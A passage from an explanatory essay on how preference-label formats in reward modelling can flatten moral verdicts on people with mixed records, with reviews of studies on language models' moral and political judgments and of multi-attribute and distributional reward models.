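Binary labels avoid direct comparisons, but they can produce the same tie. Suppose the raters keep their earlier rankings and mark everyone above a cut-off as good. If the cut-off falls in the middle, raters thinking about the rescue approve of the rescuer and the neighbour, and raters thinking about the massacre approve of the neighbour and the bystander. The rescuer and the bystander each get 50 percent approval. The table also shows results for stricter and more lenient raters.

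| Raters approve of | Neighbour | Rescuer | Bystander | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their first choice | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their top two | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Their top three | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The rescuer always gets 50 percent, which matches a decent neighbour's score when raters are strict and a thief's when they are lenient. Adding thieves to the pool no longer changes the result directly, because raters judge each person alone. It could still change the result indirectly, if reading about several thieves makes raters more generous towards everybody else.

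### How strongly raters feel

Neither kind of label records how strongly a rater feels. Suppose raters could score people from −10 to 10 and gave the neighbour 2, the bystander 0 and the thief −2. Those thinking about the rescue give the rescuer 8, and those thinking about the massacre give −10. The rescuer's average is −1, which is below the bystander and above the thief. If the raters thinking about the massacre gave −3 instead, the average would be 2.5, which is above the neighbour. Every rater would still rank the four people in the same order, so every pairwise comparison would have the same result.

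Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Some sets of opinions produce the same comparisons but different average scores, so no training method can always tell from comparisons alone which option has the higher average, however many comparisons there are. They also showed that an option's Borda count is equivalent to its average position in raters' rankings. The rescuer's count averages first place with last place, and is the same whether the raters who chose last place felt mild disapproval or horror.

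Ignoring strength of feeling is sometimes right. If developers averaged scores, a few raters with extreme views could outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. They also found that comparisons give the same order as average scores when, roughly, hidden context shifts raters' opinions of each option independently and by similar amounts. That may be a reasonable assumption for four summaries of the same article, but it fails badly for these four people, because a change of focus moves the rescuer from first to last and leaves the other three in the same order.

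### When the response format changes the verdict

Labels record only part of a rater's moral ranking, even if that ranking is fixed, as assumed so far. People's rankings can also change depending on how researchers ask about them.

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2017), Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues gave 300 online participants versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill several workers. Some participants could divert it onto a side track, killing one person to save three, and 75.5 percent said they would. Others could drop a man through a trapdoor in front of it, killing one to save five, and 41 percent said they would. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to act in only one. In that group, 45 percent chose to drop the man, 18.1 percent chose to divert the boxcar, and 37.2 percent did nothing.

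Part of this shift comes from a change in the situation rather than the format. In the combined version, diverting the boxcar leaves five other people to die, which was not true when that emergency stood alone. Still, participants who saw the cases together favoured the action that people had found less acceptable when they saw it by itself. In later experiments, participants had to choose one of the two harmful actions, and they preferred the one that saved more lives. A pairwise comparison without a tie button similarly forces a rater to choose between the rescuer and the bystander, even if the rater would rather not rank them.

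Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, avoided the problem of the changed situation by having people rate the same acts either separately or together. Their six studies, with 719 participants, compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Their earlier conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives detailed figures for a similar but not identical set of five studies. In one, 305 people rated pairs of acts such as violently killing someone to save 100 others and indirectly killing someone to save five. When different people rated each act, the direct killing averaged 0.13 and the indirect killing 1.32. When the same people rated both, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50.

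The order reversed, but the gap was only 0.09, so a safer reading is that people who saw the acts side by side no longer thought the direct killing was worse. This suggests that binary labels and pairwise comparisons might record the rescuer differently. A rater who judges the rescuer alone might react mainly to the shooting of sixty villagers, while one who sees the rescuer beside the bystander might pay more attention to the sixty people who got away. The experiments concerned single acts, not whole lives, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

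The poster's other studies varied how participants answered. Some chose which act was more right. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in the number of lives that would make the two acts equally right, and the researchers inferred their preference from that number. Direct killing to save 100 lives was preferred 60 percent of the time in the choice task and 92 percent in the matching task. When 134 students later did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, the gap remained. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same pattern among 500 people comparing treatments, who gave effectiveness more priority over quality of life in matching tasks than when they chose or rated.

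One comparison suggests that pairwise labels are not particularly to blame. Among the 134 students, those who chose between the acts favoured the direct killing 54 percent of the time, and those who rated both acts on a scale favoured it 52 percent of the time, which is not a reliable difference. A developer who replaced pairwise comparisons with ratings would collect more detail but might well get the same verdicts. Asking people how many lives would balance a massacre would probably produce different verdicts. It isn't obvious which verdicts better reflect what people believe.

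### What a reward model can still recover

The four-person example treats each person as an entry with a score. The best reason to doubt step 5 is that a real reward model takes text as input, including the user's question. Suppose half the raters judged the four people on "Who would you trust to hide your family?" and half on "Who would you want guarding prisoners?" If the developer records the question, the context is no longer hidden, and the model can learn to rank the rescuer first for one question and last for the other. The same applies when users ask a chatbot specifically about a general's years in the resistance or his conduct in a later war.

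Reading the text doesn't help a reward model when the text omits the deciding factor. If raters see the same description and question but still disagree, a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Methods that predict a spread of scores could at least show the disagreement. Learning from text also has risks, because changing the score of one answer changes the scores of similar answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. The proof doesn't show that this is common.

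Pairwise labels can be enough for a single question, because choosing between two answers requires only knowing which is better. If a chatbot has to choose between two descriptions of the rescuer, the size of the gap between them makes no difference. But a language model learns habits that it applies to many questions, and *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that a ranking may then not be enough.

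They describe three strategies and three questions. With illustrative numbers added, strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 on each. If the model can't tell the questions apart and must use one strategy for all three, C is best, with a total of 2.7 against 2 for A and 1 for B. But C doesn't come first on any question, and the Borda count picks A. For example, A might be describing only a general's achievements. Most people who ask about him could find that slightly more pleasant to read, while a survivor of his massacre would find it far worse.

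Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model performing far below the best possible level. They say the problem mainly affects tasks that need robust strategies, such as long chains of reasoning, and is less serious for instruction-following and safety training, where preference data has worked well. A question about a historical figure usually needs only a short answer, so the case for using comparisons still largely holds when the model can recognise who is asking and why.

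The remaining reply is that developers collect many comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that many simple choices together can reveal how strong preferences are, because people choose the better option more consistently when the gap is larger. This inference works when raters share one scale, but it misleads for the rescuer, who wins 50 percent of comparisons against everybody. That record looks like a series of close calls, though no rater in the example thought any of them was close.

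More comparisons by the same person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater can distinguish indifferent raters from opposing camps. Suppose each rater in the example compares the rescuer with the neighbour and then with the thief. If raters keep the same focus, half choose the rescuer both times and half never do, whereas if they chose at random, half would choose the rescuer exactly once. The developer has to record who gave which answer, and the reward model needs some way to use that information, because fitting one score to the pooled choices discards it.

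Procaccia and colleagues note that an answer in chatbot data may appear only once when a language model writes new answers for each comparison. The table of wins that showed the rescuer's unusual record would then have only one entry per row. A developer could group similar answers, but would first have to decide which ones are similar.

### Why direct verdicts lose more

The flattening argument is strongest when raters judge people directly. Raters who focus on different deeds then move the same person's score in opposite directions, and the final score depends on how many thieves or neighbours happened to be in the dataset. Recording the practical question with each label would reduce this loss, but "Who is the better person?" doesn't give a reward model any way to separate the person's good deeds from the harmful ones.

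Comparisons of answers mostly avoid this contest. Both answers normally respond to the same question, so raters compare descriptions of the rescuer with each other, not with descriptions of the bystander. If both groups of raters value completeness, a full account can win every comparison.

That protection depends on what the raters prefer and which answers the language model writes. Suppose one answer covers both the rescue and the massacre, one covers only the rescue, and one covers only the massacre. If half the raters rank the rescue answer first, half rank the massacre answer first, and everybody ranks the full answer second, all three have a Borda count of 0.5, so the full answer has no advantage. If the language model never writes a full answer, raters can't choose it. The protection also disappears when the user asks for a plain verdict on the rescuer.

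## What language models say about mixed records

Researchers have already asked finished models for plain verdicts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues, whose two-act profiles most resemble the rescuer's, had ten language models choose repeatedly between two people. Two other groups studied how models treat real political figures. None of the three studies has the full answers of the models' raters, so none can prove distortion. They could still reveal a symptom of it, such as a model that rates an extreme record and an ordinary one alike.

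### Turning forced choices into ratings

Zhang and colleagues started with 229 single acts. A language model rated each on a five-level scale from −2 (extreme harm or a grave crime) to +2 (exceptional and often self-sacrificing virtue), with 0 for acts of no moral weight, such as drinking orange juice in a gym. Three people checked 69 of the acts, and their median label matched the model's on 60 and was one level away on the other nine. The acts also fell under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, five headings from a theory in moral psychology.

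The researchers built descriptions of people from 20 acts, one from each heading at every level except zero. They paired each act with every act from a different heading, which produced 160 people with two acts each. One of these people pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning vehicle and also had drinks with a colleague during working hours.

Each model made about 1,700 choices between acts and 1,200 between people, for a total of 29,134 across the ten. The researchers converted the choices into ratings with the Elo method, which comes from chess. If A has the rating *R*ₐ and B has the rating *R*ᵦ, the method predicts that

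P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

Elo uses the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. It updates the ratings after every choice instead of finding the best fit to all the choices at once. Everybody starts at 1000. The winner of a comparison gains 32 × (1 − P) points, where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. If someone rated 1100 beats someone rated 1000, P is 0.64 and the winner gains 11.5 points. If the lower-rated person wins, they gain 20.5 points.

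The Elo method can count a draw as half a win. But the prompts required the models to choose, so a model couldn't answer that two people were equally good or that it couldn't rank them.

### Mostly addition, with a premium for extremes

Zhang and colleagues added the ratings of each person's two acts and checked how well the sum predicted the rating of the person. On average, the sum explained 73 percent of the variance, ranging from 56 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 percent for Qwen3.5-Flash. Some of the unexplained variance must be noise, since each person appeared in only about 15 comparisons per model.

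The ratings of people were also closer together than the sums of their acts' ratings. When one person's acts had a combined rating 100 points higher than another's, the person's own rating was only about 86 points higher. To check whether their procedure caused this, the researchers ran it on a simulated judge that always chose the person with the higher sum. In the simulation the gap was 97 points, so the procedure accounts for only a small part of the effect.

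To the extent that models add up a person's acts, a great good and a great wrong will offset each other and leave the person somewhere in the middle. But addition doesn't explain one comparison. People with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong had an average rating of 1098, while people with two minor virtues averaged 1063, even though the acts of the two groups added up to almost the same total (2119 and 2120). All ten models rated the first group higher, and an extra run with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced a similar gap of 38 points. The researchers call this an extremity premium. They report that it remained when they allowed for a curved relationship between the ratings and when they replaced the model's intensity labels with human ones.

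By the Elo formula, a modest lead of 35 points gives the person with the extreme virtue a 55 percent chance of winning a direct comparison. The real preference may be stronger, because ratings that start at 1000 and change only 15 times may not have spread out fully.

Similarly, among people with worse records, those with two minor wrongs outranked those with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue. The totals matched less closely here, so Zhang and colleagues treat this result as weaker evidence.

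Both results fit an average that gives extreme deeds more weight, one of the rules psychologists have proposed for human judgment. The table uses the five levels as scores, weights each act by the size of its score, and includes a neutral first impression with a weight of 1. These weights are illustrative.

| Levels of the two acts | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| +2 and −1 | 0.75 |
| +1 and +1 | 0.67 |
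| −1 and −1 | −0.67 |
| −2 and +1 | −0.75 |
| +2 and −2 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 |

The first four rows reproduce the order the researchers found. The rescuer and the bystander, in the last two rows, have the same score. If wrongs counted slightly more, the rescuer would score below the bystander, and the first four rows would stay in order. We therefore can't infer from an extremity premium how a model would rate someone who has done both great good and great harm.

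### Extreme virtue with extreme wrong

Twenty of the 160 people combined an extreme virtue with an extreme wrong. Zhang and colleagues plot this group's average rating in a chart but do not state the number in the text, and their main comparison concerns other groups.

An exact figure wouldn't reveal whether the models flatten such records, because nobody in the study resembles the bystander. The study's profiles leave out level 0, so everyone in them had done something at least slightly good or bad. The nearest substitute is a person with a minor virtue and a minor wrong, such as someone who gave a homeless person a spare sandwich and drank during working hours. If the models rated that group and the extreme one similarly, they might be losing information, or they might be weighing good against harm in a way that makes the two extremes cancel out.

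Four of the twenty did good much like the rescuer's. They issued thousands of protective documents to persecuted people and stopped deportation transports to get people to safety. One is also a judge who took bribes and jailed innocent people, another is a member of the clergy who sexually abused children, a third dumped toxic waste in a neighbourhood's water, and the fourth threw a cat across a room for scratching the furniture. None of them ordered a massacre. All four count as having done an extreme wrong, though few readers would put the fourth in the same class as the other three.

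Very bad acts are also hard to rate by this method. Ten models each compared 20 acts, and in 24 of the 200 combinations of model and act, the act won every comparison or lost every one. Twenty of those 24 involved an extreme act. When an act always loses, its rating depends on how many comparisons it was in and what it was compared with, not on how bad it is, so a murder and a massacre that both lost every time could end up with similar ratings.

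### Divided people and similar models

Zhang and colleagues compared the models with their 25 human participants on ten of the choices between people. In five, one person's acts were clearly stronger, and participants agreed with the models 91 percent of the time. The other five tested the premium for extremes, and agreement fell to 62 percent, with 14 to 18 participants siding with the models on each choice. After adjusting for repeated answers from the same people, the researchers estimated a range of 49 to 76 percent for that agreement, so an even split is possible.

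That range would be 54 to 70 percent if all 125 answers were independent. It widens when the calculation keeps each participant's five answers together, which happens when the same people tend to answer the same way each time. Some participants apparently sided with the models fairly steadily while others opposed them, which looks more like a split between two groups than indecision within each of the 25 people. But the models preferred option A in four of the five choices, so the consistency could also come from participants who habitually picked A.

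The ten models gave the 160 people very similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.94 between pairs of models. This does not show that training has removed a disagreement that exists among humans, because each model's ratings combine more than a thousand choices, while each participant answered each question once. Ten large groups of people might also agree about which person was ahead, even if the members of every group were split 62 to 38. A fairer test would ask each model the same question many times and see whether it picked the favourite about 62 percent of the time or every time.

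It is also unclear which question the models and people answered. In the October 2026 version of their paper, the researchers say they asked which person was morally better. In an earlier version, they say they asked which person a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Yet both versions contain identical slopes for all ten models and identical human votes, which two different questions would almost never produce. The question matters because people may want to save a child whatever the child has done, and one of the 20 acts is a child making fun of a sibling.

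### Descriptions of political figures

The largest study that uses real people, who have reputations that invented people lack, is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). It covers 19 models and 3,991 politicians, activists, soldiers and other public figures, using whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supports. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* with the same counts.

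The researchers asked a model to "tell me about" a person, without mentioning morality. In a new conversation, they showed the same model the description it had written and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, giving it five answers to choose from, ranging from "very negative" to "very positive". They converted these answers to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged them over figures who shared an ideological tag, such as support for human rights or involvement in corruption.

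The averages varied with the language and the developer. Chinese models answering in Chinese described many Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably than American models did in English. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Models from the same country also differed, with Google's Gemini describing figures associated with equality and the environment more favourably than xAI's Grok did.

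A free description can cover both the good and the harm a person did, but the five-point answer cannot. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, Claude wrote about Edward Snowden, who leaked classified information about American surveillance programs, and then rated its own text "neutral". An account of Paul Aussaresses that covered both his parachuting into occupied France and the torture in Algeria might well get the same rating, and so might a paragraph about a minor official who did little worth describing.

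In such a case, the measurement would cause the flattening, and the model's own text might contain everything a reader needs. Buyl and colleagues have made their data freely available, so other researchers could measure separately how much good and how much harm each description reports.

### Favourability towards authoritarian leaders

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the leaders of 197 countries. For each leader, a model answered 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, each on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −1 to +1 and averaged them to get their main score.

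One question is whether the leader can get things done, and another is whether thinking about the leader evokes fear. A model could answer yes to both, but the average would hide this. Suppose one leader gets 20 answers that are as favourable as possible and 19 that are as unfavourable as possible. The average is 1/39, or about 0.03. A second leader, with 20 mildly favourable answers and 19 mildly unfavourable ones, gets about 0.01. The averages are almost the same, although the first leader's answers are much stronger in both directions. This information is easy to keep, because the 39 answers exist separately before anyone averages them.

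All eight models gave democratic leaders a higher average score than authoritarian ones in both English and Mandarin. Every model scored authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, and in six of the eight the gap between the two groups was smaller in Mandarin. DeepSeek V3's gap fell from 0.18 in English to 0.05 in Mandarin, while the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta grew slightly.

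In a second test, which began with open answers, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities. The prompts didn't mention politics. Another language model then picked out the political figures and classified them as democratic or authoritarian. On average, 36 percent of the political figures named in English were authoritarian, as were 42 percent of those named in Mandarin. The authoritarian figures included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The models may have taken "role model" to mean an important person, since the authoritarian share fell, though not to zero, when the researchers defined the term as someone who benefits others.

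This second score depends only on the name, not on anything else a model might say about the person. The researchers note that some figures "resist binary labeling". An authoritarian leader also doesn't necessarily have a mixed moral record, because the category describes how a person held power, not what they achieved or whom they killed. These results are evidence that models sometimes present such leaders favourably, but they don't show whether a model with information about both great good and great harm fails to take either into account.

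### Other possible causes

If a model did describe the rescuer and the bystander in the same lukewarm terms, the format of the labels would be one of several possible causes, and none of these studies separates it from the others.

Models may instead learn their verdicts from the text they are trained on before any rater is involved. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, present six studies as evidence that government control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. In two audits of commercial models, they found that questions in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. If newspapers in one language always call a general a hero, a model can pick up that verdict without any preference labels. The same process could explain much of the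 difference between languages in the other two studies of political figures. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

Developers' rules could have a similar effect. If a company tells its model to stay neutral about controversial people, the model will give bland verdicts on the rescuer, no matter how detailed the company's labels were.

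The tests may also create the pattern they are meant to detect. Rozado (2025) objects in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that making a model pick from a fixed list of answers is unlike normal chatbot use. This objection applies to the forced choices in the study of two-act profiles and to the 39 poll questions, but much less to open requests for a description. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also excluded responses without a valid answer, and warn that high refusal rates make the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta less informative. For a person like the rescuer, refusing to give one verdict may be the most accurate answer available, since some raters who could answer in full would also refuse to give one.

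If labels distort a model's verdicts on such people, they may also harm its behaviour on other subjects. Experiments have shown that further training on narrow facts or opinions about a single figure or outlook can change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data didn't cover.

Comparing one model before and after preference training would rule out differences in the earlier training text, because both versions learned from the same text, but it would not isolate the effect of the labels' format. Preference training can also change a model's tone, caution and answer length, and developers often introduce their own rules at the same stage, through the instructions to raters or the principles that guide AI labels. The earlier version may also be poor at answering questions, so an apparent change in its moral verdicts may really be a change in its ability to follow instructions.

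Researchers can isolate the effect of the recording format only by keeping the judgments fixed and varying the format. Ali and colleagues came close when they trained models on the same ratings combined in different ways, but some of their methods left less training data, and the ratings were of chatbot answers, not people's lives.

### An experiment with invented lives

An easy first step would be to repeat the study of two-act profiles with a few changes. Researchers could add people whose acts are both at level 0, allow "neither is better" and "I can't rank them" as separate answers, and report the results for people with an extreme virtue and an extreme wrong. That would show whether finished models treat the rescuer and the bystander alike, but not why.

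Finding the cause requires training models. The researchers could write several hundred short biographies of people like the rescuer, the neighbour, the bystander and the thief, all invented so that no model could have read about them before. Raters would score each person's good and harm separately, give an overall verdict if they had one, explain it, and say which of two people they would pick if they had to. The researchers would then derive every kind of label from this one set of answers, because collecting each kind separately could change the raters' verdicts as well as the labels.

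Next, they would train copies of one model on different versions of the labels. One copy would get only the winners of the comparisons, another only "good" or "bad", and another the separate scores. A fourth would get randomly assigned winners, to show what the training does when the labels contain no information, and a fifth would get no preference training. All the trained copies would see the same biographies the same number of times. Since two training runs on identical data can produce different models, each version would need several runs.

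The test would use new biographies, which the raters had judged in a separate set of answers. Each copy would write an open-ended description of the person, then give a verdict or decline to give one. Readers who didn't know which copy had written a description would score the good and the harm it reported. The researchers would measure distortion directly by comparing these scores and the copies' verdicts with the raters' own. To distinguish a 60 percent rate of a given error from a 50 percent rate by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 385 independent answers from each copy.

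| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Copies trained on winners are further from the raters than copies trained on separate scores | The format of the labels |
| Every copy is equally far from the raters, including the one without preference training | Text the model learned from earlier |
| The gap appears only when researchers add a rule about staying neutral | Developers' rules |
| The gap disappears when the model may decline to rank people | The test's forced choice |

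More than one of these could be true. Using invented people also removes the influence of reputation, which may be large for someone like Aussaresses. If the labels' format mattered for invented people, the researchers would have to repeat the test with real people to find out whether a few thousand labels can outweigh what a model has already learned from decades of news reports and biographies.

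## Rewards that keep more than one number

In the proposed experiment with invented lives, one copy of the model learns from separate scores for good and harm. Researchers have built similar reward models since 2023, although these score chatbot answers, not people. Some produce a multi-attribute reward, which scores several qualities separately and so can show that an answer is accurate but rude. Others can show that raters disagree about an answer by producing a range of possible scores for its overall quality.

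### Separate scores for separate qualities

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split the usual judgment in two because helpfulness and safety can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Raters marked each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness.

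The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, but the cost model also learns from the safe-or-unsafe labels, which give its scale a meaningful zero. Unsafe answers should cost more than 0 and safe ones less. The language model then learns to maximise

reward − λ × cost

where λ sets how much harm counts. Training raises λ when the average cost is over a limit and lowers it when the average is under.

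Over three rounds, the share of test answers that raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100, but in comparisons judged by GPT-4, none balanced the two aims as well. Raters agreed more often when they judged the two qualities separately (69.00 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65 percent). Some of the disagreement about which answer was better therefore probably came from raters weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

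*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the cost model must give one of two answers a higher cost even when both are harmless. The safe-or-unsafe labels should keep both costs below zero, but the paper gives examples of safe answers that the cost model scored in the unsafe range.

A month after *Safe RLHF*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at the chip company NVIDIA released *HelpSteer*, a dataset in which about 200 raters scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They wanted to know what makes an answer helpful, because a model trained only on which answer won may learn to prefer long ones. The other four scores together explained 73 percent of the variation in helpfulness.

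They used the scores in a method called SteerLM. One model learns to predict the scores, then scores a large set of answers. The language model then learns to write answers that match whatever scores a developer requests, such as 4 for everything. The resulting model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades. This was the highest score at the time for an open model that had not learned from a more powerful one.

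*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five qualities but used at least three raters per answer. Its reward model outputs a number for each quality, and training penalizes the squared gap between that number and the raters' score. The largest version picked the better answer in 92.0 percent of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and ranked first in June 2024.

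The five scores can't fully explain the model's accuracy. The same base model reached 88.8 percent when trained on HelpSteer2 and 73.9 percent when trained on Anthropic's pairwise comparisons, but only 66.1 percent when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had ratings for the same five qualities. More careful labeling and better answers to label probably mattered more. The researchers also searched for the weights that worked best on this test when combining the scores, which may have inflated the results.

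Fixed weights can't suit every question, so *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the user's question. The model predicts 19 scores, learned from eight datasets of ratings. A small additional network, trained on pairwise comparisons, then assigns each score a weight. Safety can therefore count heavily when a question invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it concerns algebra.

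ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it builds on. It did much better on reasoning and difficult conversations, and slightly worse on easy conversations. But ArmoRM was also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate scores.

### From fixed scores to written reasons

NVIDIA moved away from fixed scores in its next datasets. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed list of qualities may not be enough, since a low mark for correctness doesn't show where in a long answer the mistake is. They recruited more than 7,000 raters, who wrote two to ten sentences about each answer, and had other people revise answers to follow the comments. They then trained one model to comment on drafts and another to revise them. With help from both, a language model scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test with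 difficult questions, just ahead of DeepSeek R1's 92.3 in March 2025. A rater could write that an answer about the rescuer leaves out the village, which none of the five scores could show.

A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), dropped the separate scores. For each of 40,476 pairs of answers, three to five raters gave one comparison, from −3 to 3, and a short reason. Reward models trained on the comparisons scored 82.4 percent on one test and 73.7 percent on another, about ten points above the previous best. This shows that a reward model can do very well without separate scores, though they might still be useful, since the improvement could have come from having more varied questions than HelpSteer2 and many specialist raters.

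The researchers' method of cleaning this dataset could erase a disagreement about the rescuer. For each pair of answers, they kept the three ratings that agreed most, and they discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. If three of five raters strongly preferred an answer that emphasises the rescue and two strongly preferred one that emphasises the massacre, the dataset would contain only three unanimous ratings in favour of the first answer. If four raters split evenly between the two answers, the dataset would not include the pair at all.

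Developers have also increasingly used rubrics since 2025. A rubric is a checklist for a particular question, with points for each item. An AI judge checks an answer against the list, and the total becomes the reward. A rubric about the rescuer might give three points for describing the rescue, three for describing the massacre and one for getting the dates right. This keeps the massacre as a separate item if the rubric's writer knows about it.

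Giving a reward model more information about an answer can improve its performance without making it produce more than one score. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models each answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the question and whether it was a refusal. Performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the models still gave each answer a single score.

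### A range of scores

Separate scores require somebody to name the qualities in advance. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary training ranks options by their average wins, proposed distributional preference learning, which doesn't require naming them. The reward model gives each option a range of possible scores, representing how the score would vary with the rater or with what a rater had in mind. The range doesn't represent a shortage of data, so more labels won't necessarily narrow it.

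One version describes the range with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μₐ − μᵦ) / √(σₐ² + σᵦ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices more probable.

In the four-person example, the rescuer has an even record against each of the others, which no single score could match. Adding a second number, the standard deviation, helps a great deal. Suppose the neighbour, the bystander and the thief have means of 1, 0 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.1 each, while the rescuer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The formula then predicts that the rescuer will beat the neighbour 48 percent of the time and the thief 52 percent of the time, and that the neighbour will almost always beat the thief.

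Siththaranjan and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in scores the options themselves explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

The measure is 1 if every option has one definite score, and close to 0 if the ranges are much wider than the gaps between the means. In the earlier example, the neighbour scores 2, the bystander 0, the thief −2, and the rescuer either 8 or −10. The four means have a variance of about 2.2. The rescuer's scores have a variance of 81 and the others' have none, so the average variance is about 20.3. So r² is 2.2/22.5, or about 0.10, compared with 1 if the rescuer is left out.

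The researchers tested the measure on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The value was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the method, which gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, produced 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the halves lowered the value in both versions. But 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, so a developer can't treat any particular value as a sign that data is mixed.

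A developer can also be cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range instead of at the mean. At the 1st percentile, the fixed-score version preferred the harmful answer for 13.4 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 32.1 percent at the mean and 25.1 percent for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent either way, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

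Such caution could encourage bland answers about the rescuer. Suppose a full account has a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, because some readers find it too harsh and others too lenient. A vague paragraph about a "complex figure" has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the full account gets about −1.0 and the vague paragraph gets about 0.7.

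A wide range is a sign of conflict but doesn't show what the conflict is about. Siththaranjan and colleagues knew that helpfulness was competing with harmlessness because they knew how raters had labeled the data. With the rescuer, raters could be giving the deeds different moral weight, unaware of one of them, or loyal to a side in the war. The researchers recommend that people read the options with wide ranges to work out the cause.

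### Fixing the width and shape of the range

Pairwise labels also can't determine how wide the ranges are, because the formula predicts the same choices if every mean and standard deviation doubles. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that two more yes-or-no labels for each option are enough to fix this. One records whether the option clears a low bar and the other whether it clears a high bar, which amounts to sorting options into bad, normal and good.

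These labels could distinguish the rescuer from the bystander. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and 2 percent of raters call the bystander bad, 2 percent say good and 96 percent say normal. For the rescuer, 46 percent say bad, 46 percent say good and 8 percent say normal. Each person's standard deviation is the distance between the bars divided by the distance between the *z* values for the shares of raters who put that person above each bar.

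| | Above the low bar | Above the high bar | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 98% (*z* = 2) | 2% (*z* = −2) | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Rescuer | 54% (*z* = 0.1) | 46% (*z* = −0.1) | 0 | 2/0.2 = 10 |

In their experiments, Fang and colleagues had another reward model or a language model score each answer, rather than asking raters these questions, and then divided the scores into three bands. The ranges therefore partly reflect how another model scores answers. With one dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7 percent for an ordinary reward model, 73.2 percent for one that added a standard deviation without the extra labels, and 82.1 percent for the best variant. Some of the gain may have come from information already in the scoring model. On a second test, the same variant did worse than the ordinary model, with 56.3 percent against 59.3 percent.

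A bell curve has only one peak, so it's a poor description of someone whom half the raters admire and half despise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to every rating on a fixed scale, so its distribution can have two peaks. Suppose the rescuer has a 50 percent chance of a 1 and a 50 percent chance of a 10, while the neighbour always gets a 7 and the thief always gets a 3. The rescuer then beats each of them half the time, as in the four-person example.

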